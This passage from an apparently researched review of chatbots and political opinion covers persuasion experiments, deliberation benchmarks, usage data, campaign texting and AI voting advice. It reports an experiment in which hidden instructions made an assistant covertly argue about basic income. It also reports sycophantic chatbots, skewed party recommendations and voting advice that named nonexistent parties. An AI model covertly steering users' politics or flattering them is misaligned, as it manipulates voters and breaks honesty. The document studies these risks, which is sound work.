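The neutral version also seems to have changed some opinions. In another task, participants asked about obscure policies, such as the Lacey Act, a US law against wildlife trafficking. After talking to the neutral chatbot, both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable towards the policies that liberals usually support. About four in five participants began by asking what the policy was, so they may simply have liked it once they knew what it was. Every participant talked to some version of the chatbot, so the study can't show how much people's answers would have changed without one.

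### Newer experiments with default chatbots

Aldahoul and colleagues followed their questionnaires with an experiment on 1,523 Americans, using models released as recently as 2026. Participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before giving their opinion on a proposal, many of them chatted for three minutes with a model chosen for its especially liberal or conservative questionnaire answers on that topic. The researchers told some of these models to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

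Telling the models to argue for a side increased their effect by 10.6 percentage points. The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (estimated at −0.2 points), though the data are compatible with an effect of up to about 1.4 points, judging from how the study converts its other results. Chatting with a model told to present both sides also made no detectable difference compared with no chat.

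This conflicts with Potter and colleagues less than it seems to. Participants could only answer "support" or "oppose", so someone who moved from 60 to 62 on a 100-point scale would have given the same answer before and after. The conversations were also short, at three minutes.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) gave people more time and a finer scale, and did find an effect. 616 people in the UK rated feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. A version with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A version told to hold that feminism has not gone far enough moved them 0.96 points in the same direction, and one told to hold that it has gone too far moved them 0.38 points the other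 way.

The default version was about as influential as a version assigned the "too far" position. The "too far" version argued poorly. When people disagreed with it, it addressed their reasons in only about a quarter of conversations, compared with 83% for the version assigned the opposite position. A model's slant may affect how well it argues each position, even when its instructions for the two sides are equivalent.

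Flattery doesn't seem to explain the changes in opinion. The researchers judged the default version sycophantic in 98% of conversations, meaning it reinforced the user's views and avoided really challenging them. Sycophancy was associated with people feeling that the chatbot agreed with them and was persuasive, but not with any change in their opinions. However, so few conversations were free of sycophancy that the researchers had little to compare.

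The study covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. A shift to the left doesn't have to come from a slanted model, since people in the British learning trial moved towards progressive positions whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. To judge whether such a shift is harmful, researchers need some idea of what people would think if they were well informed by a fair process.

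### Deliberative polls as a standard

DeliberationBench, the benchmark by Hewitt and colleagues, uses deliberative polls for this purpose. These polls survey participants before and after they read balanced material, discuss the issues in small groups, and question experts who disagree with each other.

The researchers give several reasons for treating the result as a fair standard. People who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that this is a fair way to think about it. Participants learn facts and hear arguments they would otherwise have missed. If they change their minds, they do so mainly because they have found reasons they accept, so the process respects their autonomy.

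The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four US polls conducted between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine concern taxes, benefits, energy and voting, such as giving every adult $1,000 a month or making election day a holiday. The other 36 are about how chatbots should behave. The researchers randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. For the policy discussions, the only instruction in the system prompt was to keep the model's name and maker secret.

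For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the chats with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the chats, and the association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such association among people who had talked about travel, so it seems to come from discussing the policies.

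The six models had similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others. For example, participants rated DeepSeek's replies highly but rated GPT-5's lower than the other models' on most qualities.

The chats did not measurably narrow the partisan gap, which is one of the main benefits of deliberation. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. After the chats, it had changed by only 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. People's answers became less spread out in the polls and slightly more spread out after the chats, but the increase after the chats was not clearly larger than in the control group.

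Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, since chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do. They did not test this, and Frantzi and colleagues' results give it little support. A simpler possibility is that people in a deliberative poll meet people they disagree with, while someone talking to a chatbot does not.

### What the comparison can show

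On the political proposals, participants' answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the 0–10 scale, but this figure ignores direction. If one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, the average movement is 1 and the net change is 0. The people who discussed policy moved more than the control group, but 0.94 is not the difference between the two groups, so it can't be compared with the persuasive effects in other experiments.

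A similar average shift also doesn't show that people changed their minds for similar reasons. Suppose a deliberative poll raises support for nuclear power by one point because people learn how new reactors handle waste. A chatbot that listed only the benefits and never mentioned waste might raise support by the same amount, and the benchmark would score both equally. Likewise, if the polls moved people to the left on most proposals, a chatbot with a left-wing slant would match them whatever arguments it used. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ, and they advise companies not to train models to match the polls.

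The p-values are evidence that some association exists, not that it is strong. Chatbots and polls could still move people in opposite directions on many proposals. The proposals also overlap, so the evidence is weaker than 65 independent proposals would provide. Three of them concern ranked-choice voting, in local, state and congressional elections, and people who change their minds about one will probably change their minds about all three.

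Deliberative polls are open to dispute because no choice of experts or briefing material is completely neutral. The tax and benefit questions come from a 2019 poll, and well-informed people might answer them differently now. A chatbot could also improve on a poll by telling people something important that the briefing material left out, but it would score worse on the benchmark for doing so.

For these reasons, a mismatch with the polls is a stronger reason to investigate a chatbot than a match is to trust it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one by one and are especially concerned about any that would benefit the company that made the model. More than half of their proposals concern how companies should design chatbots, so the benchmark could show, for example, whether a company's model makes people more willing to let chatbots use their personal data.

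## How much persuasion happens in everyday use of chatbots?

Outside paid experiments, people mostly use chatbots for things other than politics. Researchers tested a chatbot that covertly argued for one side, in conditions close to everyday use. Using it for eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of a single conversation devoted to the subject.

### How often politics comes up

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, and requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or roughly 5. Because these counts are so small, neither percentage is precise.

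Anthropic found that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in September. People were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on prominent contests. Voters tend to know little about these lower-profile races and measures, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots told to persuade had their largest effect on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure. People also ask the most just before the vote, when persuasion has the least time to fade.

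Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, gives a much lower figure for politics. "Politics and public record" accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation and more than 20% in an analysis or summary, while only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. That 3% is about 0.015% of all US conversations, which is close to Anthropic's figure for requests about how to vote, although the two categories aren't the same.

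Free Systems also estimated how much an election increases political use of chatbots. In eight states with enough data that held primaries in May, the share of conversations that were political rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May. It barely changed in 22 states that voted later. After allowing for the trend in those other states, Free Systems estimated that a primary raises the share by about 20%. That may be too low, since people in the May states were already searching for election information in April.

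*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed the largest collection of conversations, 4.3 million from three public datasets covering 2023 to 2025. Of these, 3.9% were political. In nearly two-thirds of the political messages, users asked for information or an explanation, and in most of the rest they asked for help with writing or documents. Users expressed an opinion or made an argument in only 9.4% of the political messages.

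### Why the figures differ

| Conversations | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, US, April–May 2026 (Free Systems) | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% |
| Claude, US, late September 2026 (Anthropic) | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same | Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 (Anthropic) | Specifically about elections or voting | More than 5% |
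| WildChat, a free public ChatGPT service (Zu) | At least one message about government or public power | 3.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat, a site for comparing models (Zu) | The same | 3.9% |
| ShareChat, conversations that users made public (Zu) | The same | 18.7% |

Free Systems and Anthropic studied the same chatbot in the same country a few months apart, but one figure for politics is more than ten times the other. Most of the gap probably comes from their different definitions. A request for help with a school essay about immigration, for example, touches on a social issue, but its main topic is homework.

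Zu's definition is broad in a different way, because it includes drafting a complaint to a government agency or asking how a benefit works. In WildChat, only 4.8% of the political conversations were about elections and voting, or about 0.16% of all conversations. Zu also counts a conversation as political if a single message is, so long conversations are more likely to qualify. In WildChat, 2.6% of conversations with one user message counted as political, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more. The classifying model was also somewhat overinclusive. In a test, it labelled as political about a fifth of the messages that humans had judged non-political.

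The estimates depend as much on which conversations a dataset includes as on the definition. People probably share a chat about a court ruling more readily than one about a spreadsheet formula, which would help explain ShareChat's 18.7%. None of the datasets represents all chatbot users.

The share of conversations that concern elections also differs from the share of people who have such conversations. Someone who asks about the election in one of 200 conversations in a month adds very little to the first figure but counts fully in the second. So elections can take up half a percent of conversations even though 13% of British voters, in the UK AI Security Institute's survey, had used a chatbot for political information before an election. A small share can also be a large number when the total is very large. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025; if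 one in a thousand concerned an election, that would be 18 million a week.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Usage data measure how often people raise politics themselves, but a chatbot could also bring it up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how well a chatbot can persuade people this way. They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit users. The main experiment had 3,160 participants.

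For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version of the assistant. The researchers paid them to complete tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim, and those who already used another chatbot could bring their preferences with them. The researchers wanted participants to become as familiar with the assistant as people are with a real one, which a ten-minute survey experiment can't achieve. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

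The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups for eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, hidden instructions told the assistant to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary assistant, but the final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income.

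The hidden instructions allowed the assistant to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. If someone asked how automation might affect their job, for example, the assistant could mention basic income as one idea people were discussing and add a reason for or against it. A second model checked these additions and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

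Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians rarely discuss it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. They also thought AI companies were more likely to promote it than to take sides on abortion, because several people in the industry are interested in it as a response to job losses.

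Even so, the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only about a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks. The subject came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, although the researchers were paying people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

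| Outcome, in the direction the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month for every adult (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The covert effect on attitudes is statistically significant by the researchers' planned test, which was only for movement in the intended direction, but its interval extends down to zero. The 1-point change in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

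The overt conversation changed views about as much as we would expect from a survey experiment, so the participants were not unusually stubborn, and views on basic income were not unusually hard to change.

### Rarity explains only part of the gap

The covert effect is an average over everyone in the group, including those whom the assistant never tried to persuade. The effect on the people it reached must be larger. Velez and colleagues estimated it as follows:

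1. Having the covert assistant moved attitudes by 0.034 SD on average.
2. It raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% above because some conversations mentioned basic income without arguing that side.
3. Suppose the hidden instructions had no effect on anyone who never had such a conversation. The 51% must then account for the whole effect.
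4. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD for the people reached.

That estimate is still only a fifth of the 0.36 SD from the overt conversation, and the top of its confidence interval is 0.14 SD. If the rarity of openings had been the only problem, the people reached would have moved by 0.36 SD and the group's average would have been about 0.18 SD. So the lack of openings roughly halved the effect, and something else reduced it by a further factor of about five.

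Fading may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark could have come weeks before the final survey. They looked separately at people whose conversations had offered an opening for such a remark in the 24 hours before the survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, or about two-fifths of the overt effect. These people weren't a random selection, so the comparison is only suggestive.

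Having more persuasive conversations doesn't seem to have persuaded people more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would offer. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

A more likely explanation is that the assistant wrote so little about basic income. In a typical covert conversation that raised it, the sentences that mentioned it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. A passing remark can't include the many facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive, and it competes for attention with what the person wanted to know.

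An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. For about a week, the researchers gave some participants an assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the others one told to be balanced. They then paid participants to discuss social media with their assistant. This time the hidden instructions moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later, 0.10 SD remained, but the effect was undetectable after nine weeks.

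The main difference is that these conversations were about social media. Covert persuasion may therefore be much more effective when users raise the subject themselves, as they do when they ask about a candidate. The assistant could also do more in this test because it was instructed to steer web searches towards favourable sources.

### What users noticed

Compared with the control group, which had the ordinary assistant, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to think their assistant was biased (by 0.12 SD) or trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). But they did not use it detectably less during the eight weeks, and they trusted it about as much as the control group trusted theirs.

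These differences are small, but they came from one or two sentences in a small fraction of conversations. A company that wanted a larger effect would need to raise politics more often or argue harder, and both would be easier to notice. The overt chatbot scored 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade than one that chatted about autumn. Users can also switch to other chatbots, and those who stay might become warier, which would reduce the effect further.

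Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could also catch such a campaign, because the persuasion has to appear in the replies. An auditor who regularly asked a chatbot the same questions about jobs and taxes could see whether its answers had started to mention basic income. This would be harder if the chatbot chose which side to argue based on each user's views, as it did in the experiment.

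### Would a real company do better or worse?

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The payments kept people talking, and the researchers changed the home page to create openings for persuasion. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work in another 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. An assistant with an agenda on abortion would have had far fewer chances to persuade users, and those users would have had firmer opinions.

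Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion harder. The hidden instructions were deliberately mild, and the researchers didn't train the models to persuade, although such training made some models more persuasive in other experiments. Participants had known the assistant for only a month, whereas someone might use a commercial one for years. The consent form had also warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. The main experiment did not test whether a company could persuade users by slanting answers to political questions without introducing the topics itself.

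The study covered a single issue, so it can't show how these factors balance out in an election. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the last one but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. It's therefore unclear whether even that effect lasted.

A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. Suppose a state has 5 million voters, and a million of them use the same assistant. If it covertly moved 1% of those users towards one candidate, that would be 10,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. A few elections are closer than that. But the 1-point figure comes from a question on which few people had firm views, and the data are also compatible with no change. Voters choosing between two well-known candidates would probably move less.

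### The cost of a vote

A company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience, but a political campaign has to find one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, combine the two parts of the problem in one number. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and calculate:

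cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect on each person reached

The figure for the lasting effect comes from an experiment with 5,198 Americans on in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first. Five weeks later, support was still about 5 points higher in both cases.

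To estimate the cost of reaching people, the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting them to talk to a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations. Including 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 permanently changes someone's mind, each persuaded voter costs $74.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
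|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that traditional campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, based on YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals said these cost about 5 cents a view. People pay less attention to advertisements at home than in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the 1% figure, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. Dividing 5 cents by 0.0005 gives $100.

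The chatbots' apparent advantage depends almost entirely on that choice. With the median answer of 14%, an advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points and the cost would fall to about $7. With Google's own price figures for these advertisements, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, the cost would fall to between $5 and $16 even under the 1% assumption.

The researchers, meanwhile, did not lower their estimate of the chatbots' effect. They acknowledge this, and they noticed that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than the Prolific participants behind the 5-point estimate. If the real effect were half as large, each persuaded voter would cost twice as much. Changing someone's mind about tuition fees also doesn't necessarily change their vote.

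So the method is more useful than the results, which *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost unchanged from the published version of the paper. Anyone with better estimates can put them into the formula. For example, Chen and colleagues later found newer models about 50% more persuasive than a short campaign video. If the lasting effect grew by the same proportion, the $74 would fall to about $49.

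The number of people who can be reached is a separate limit. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would persuade about 5,500 voters. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would persuade 21,000 even at the lowest assumed effect. Meta could in theory reach more people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. If that rate held in an audience nearly 16,000 times as large, showing the invitation to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000 voters.

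### Campaigns that text back

Some campaigns try to reach more people by texting them first. US campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, and some now use AI to handle the replies. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person usually writes and sends the opening message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers.

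Convos sells campaigns an AI assistant that voters can text with. It advises campaigns to begin with a short introduction and a question, which Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* contrasts with the usual block of text followed by a link. The company trains each assistant on the candidate's website, past remarks and positions. It worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and wanted more than 100 in 2026, and by July it had reached about half that target.

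Response rates to AI campaign texts are low. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a political group used Convos to text more than a million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race and got more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, a rate of about 1%. Another firm, Vector Political, said that 2.5 million texts had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, also about 1%.

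If the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations had the 5-point effect Chen and colleagues assumed, they would have gained the candidate about 500 votes in a race she won by a large margin. The true number could be lower, because people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate, or higher, because voters often know little about judicial candidates. The firms' figures are counts of conversations, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

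Short text messages also take away AI's advantage over coached debaters, but a campaign could hardly afford thousands of coached debaters.

Campaigns also use these assistants to answer practical questions about voting and to learn what voters care about. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI", told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that his campaign used one to help voters feel listened to. Voters who wrote back would have been learning about his positions from an assistant designed to promote those positions.

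It is hard to know how many campaigns do this, partly because many don't want to say so publicly. Some people in the texting business doubt its value. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive campaigns, told Javaid that the risks outweigh the benefits, since a chatbot could give false information or someone could get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks AI won't save campaign texting, which voters already hate.

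### Influencing the answers

Campaigns can avoid the problem of reaching voters if they can change what ordinary chatbots tell people who ask about a candidate. The news outlet NOTUS calls this answer-engine optimisation, by analogy with the older practice of trying to rank higher in Google's results. NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists six months before the 2026 midterms and found that few campaigns had tried it.

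American Bridge, which researches Republican candidates on behalf of Democrats, began publishing its research in a form that chatbots can easily find and use. Strategists also recommend that candidates state their positions clearly and directly on their websites and post the same material on many platforms. They believe that Gemini relies more on YouTube than other chatbots do, and that Grok relies more on X posts. Wikipedia matters too, but campaigns find it difficult to edit.

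Other groups have started by finding out what the chatbots already say. The two chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign built Caucus AI, which records answers about candidates from Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, along with the sources they use. Run for Something, a progressive group that supports candidates for local office, has a similar tool called CampSight. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that CampSight began because the group wanted to know what ChatGPT was telling people about its roughly 400 endorsed candidates.

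Nobody seems to know how well these efforts work. AI companies told NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation. A chatbot that draws on many sources is also harder to influence than one that depends on a few. When thousands of news stories cover a Senate candidate, one more document may make little difference. The only sources on a county council candidate might be the candidate's website and an opponent's attack page, so a chatbot asked about that race would have to rely on one or both.

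If such efforts do succeed, they could be more effective than the hidden instructions in the basic income experiment, because they would reach voters who had already raised the subject, and the chatbot could devote its whole answer to that subject. Those voters would be using a default chatbot, so an auditor who checked its system prompt would find nothing wrong.

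## What happens when people ask a chatbot whom to vote for?

Some voters want a decision from a chatbot more than facts or arguments. They tell it what they value, for instance that they care most about rents and want lower taxes, and it names a party or candidate. Such advice falls between persuasion and teaching, since good advice doesn't change the voter's values but doesn't have to teach the voter anything either.

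Researchers can check a chatbot's voting advice against what the voter asked for. They can compare chatbots with the online tools that have matched European voters with parties since the 2000s.

### Matching by formula

A voting advice application compares a voter's policy answers with the positions of parties or candidates and reports the closest match. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), a government body, runs one called the Wahl-O-Mat. Voters used it 14.8 million times before the 2024 European Parliament election, according to *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025). As Marschall and Schrenk describe it, the tool presents 38 statements, such as "VAT should be lowered", which young voters help to write and select. Users agree, disagree, stay neutral or skip each statement, and the tool compares their answers with the parties' own.

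The bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) sets out the scoring:

1. A party gets 2 points for giving the same answer as the user, 1 if only one of them is neutral, and 0 if they give opposite answers.
2. The points count double for any statement the user marks as important.
3. Statements the user skips drop out.
4. The party's result is its points as a percentage of the maximum possible.

In the bpb's example, the user skips two statements and marks seven of the rest as important, so the maximum score is 86 points. The closest party gets 54 points (62.8%), missing more than a third of the maximum, and the next closest gets 49 (57.0%).

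Smartvote (2026), the Swiss equivalent, has finer answer scales and lets voters mark a question as unimportant, which halves its weight. Different scoring rules can match the same voter with different parties.

A more general version of the method adds up the distances between a voter and a party:

distance = sum over all issues of (importance × gap between the voter's position and the party's)

The party with the smallest total is the best match. Suppose a voter places herself on three scales from 1 to 11 and rates the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. On taxes, 1 means more services and higher taxes. On immigration, 1 means making immigration easier, and on climate, 1 means putting the climate before economic growth.

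| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B | Weighted gap, A | Weighted gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Immigration | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Climate and growth | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Total | | | | | 21 | 26 |

Party A is the better match, although Party B would be closer to the voter if every issue counted equally (6 points away, against 8 for Party A). If the voter raised the importance of immigration from 2 to 4, Party A's distance would grow to 31 and the tool would recommend Party B. She can see these calculations and disagree with them.

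### Six thousand German voters

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested whether an ordinary chatbot's model could do the same job. They used a survey taken after Germany's 2025 federal election, in which people gave their positions on the three issues above and said how important each was. They uploaded the answers of 6,022 voters to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 20 people at a time and without personal details such as age and education, and told it to name the party each person should vote for. The paper is inconsistent about whether the files included each person's actual vote, which could have influenced Gemini's choices.

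For comparison, they applied the distance formula to the same answers, using party positions from a survey of political experts. Gemini picked the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters.

The researchers also compared Gemini's choice with how each person had voted. For just over half, Gemini named a party closer to them on the three issues than the one they had voted for. It named the same party for about a third and one further away for about 12%. The average improvement was equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance, measured on the 11-point scale.

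These gains are hypothetical, since nobody in the study received the advice. They also don't show that half of German voters chose badly, because someone who voted for the Social Democrats (SPD) for its pension policy would count as better off with the Greens if the Greens were closer to that voter's views on taxes, immigration and climate.

The improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. These groups gained more because their own votes had been further from their stated positions, not because Gemini gave them better advice. Its advice fell short of the best available match by about the same amount whatever a person's interest or education. Atkinson and Saproza think these voters know less about where the parties stand. That is plausible, but these voters may also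 have based their choices on things the survey didn't ask about.

If lack of knowledge is the reason, chatbots could help people whom voting advice applications rarely reach. Users of these applications tend to be young, educated and already interested in politics, while many people who would never look for one have a chatbot on their phone.

### A tilt towards one party

Gemini told 29% of the sample to vote for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). The formula recommended the AfD to about 19%, and just under 15% of the sample had voted for it. Gemini recommended Die Linke, a far-left party, to less than 2%, while the formula recommended it to 5%. Gemini also almost never recommended the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on the left–right scale.

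Most of these differences were between parties on the same side of politics. The additional AfD recommendations went mainly to people the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most of those matched with Die Linke were recommended the SPD. A voter who knew only that they were on the right would probably not find the result odd.

Every model leaned left on the political questionnaires described earlier, so those results would not have predicted this. A model's own answers to policy questions seem to be a poor guide to which party it will recommend.

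Atkinson and Saproza offer several possible explanations. The AfD gets a lot of media and academic attention, so it may appear more often in Gemini's training data than the smaller left-wing parties. That could explain why Die Linke lost out, but not why the AfD gained at the expense of the CDU/CSU, which is also well known. Gemini may also place the CDU/CSU closer to the centre on immigration than the experts do. Or it may favour the party that takes a voter's side most strongly over the party whose position is closest to the voter's, although that should have helped Die Linke too. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right, whereas anyone who suspected the Wahl-O-Mat of bias could check by redoing the arithmetic.

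When the researchers repeated the whole exercise, 15% of people got a different party recommendation. The parties' overall shares hardly changed, so the tilt wasn't an accident of one run, but an individual's recommendation depended partly on chance.

Three issues also cover little of what affects a vote. The survey data given to Gemini contained nothing about pensions, foreign policy or the leaders' competence. It also couldn't reflect the damage the previous coalition had done to the FDP's reputation, or the stigma many Germans attach to voting for the AfD. A person might even vote for their second choice to help form a particular coalition. The formula ignored all of this too, so comparing it with Gemini is fair, but that doesn't make either a good guide to how someone should vote.

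Real users would also give a chatbot much messier information. Few people rate their views on immigration on a scale from 1 to 11, and what they told it in earlier conversations may affect its answer.

### Adding a chatbot to a voting tool

Users often don't understand the statements in voting advice applications, and conversation could help with this. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Euronews that people who meet ten unfamiliar concepts in the Wahl-O-Mat end up "randomly clicking stances". The formula then matches them to parties based on answers they didn't mean.

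*I Need a CAVAA* (Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2022) compared a regular Dutch-style tool with one that let users ask an assistant to explain the statements. In an experiment with 229 people, those with the assistant felt they knew more about politics and answered more factual questions correctly. But assistants of this type give answers that people wrote in advance, so they can't invent a party's position as a large language model can.

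Before the 2024 European election, Zhu and colleagues had 331 people in Germany talk to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a large language model. Participants could ask it anything about the election. It then took them through ten policy statements, explained how their answers compared with the parties' positions, and ranked the parties. Participants found it clear and informative. Those with less education were more likely to feel informed, as were those with moderately low confidence in their ability to understand politics.

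In this study, learning was only self-reported, and every participant used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group. The learning experiments showed that people can gain confidence from a chatbot's explanations without gaining knowledge. The sample was also unusual. Participants leaned left, and 88% had already used the Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible German voters.

Only 39% of them responded to all ten statements, which they had to do before the chatbot would give its ranking. The typical session lasted about ten minutes, so the rest may have run out of patience or got what they wanted from asking questions. Judging by follow-up interviews, the chatbot seems to have prompted some people to reflect on their views without necessarily changing them. Others didn't trust it because it didn't disclose its sources.

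Wahl.Chat, which a team led by Michel Schimpf launched before Germany's 2025 election, deals with that complaint by relying on party manifestos. If a party's manifesto doesn't cover a question, the chatbot reports that it found no answer. In *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), Schimpf says the chatbot attributes each claim to the party instead of presenting it as fact.

AI-generated voting advice can be unreliable even when it comes in the format of a voting tool. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, several websites offered such advice. An MP complained that some of it was full of errors and even included parties that didn't exist, and the interior minister shared the concern in his reply (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026). One of the sites, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator took it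 offline. Local politics is hard for these models, as it was in the audits of voting rules, because less is written about it.

### The Dutch test

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already tested general-purpose chatbots before the national election of October 2025. It built typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat, and compared their advice with results from two conventional voting-advice tools, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

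In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the split at 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. One chatbot ranked one of the two first in over 80% of cases. The profiles covered every party in parliament, so these two parties should have come first much less often.

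*AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that chatbots almost never ranked some parties first, including the Christian Democrats and the Farmer–Citizen Movement, even when a profile exactly matched the party's views. This is harder to excuse than a disagreement between two reasonable scoring methods.

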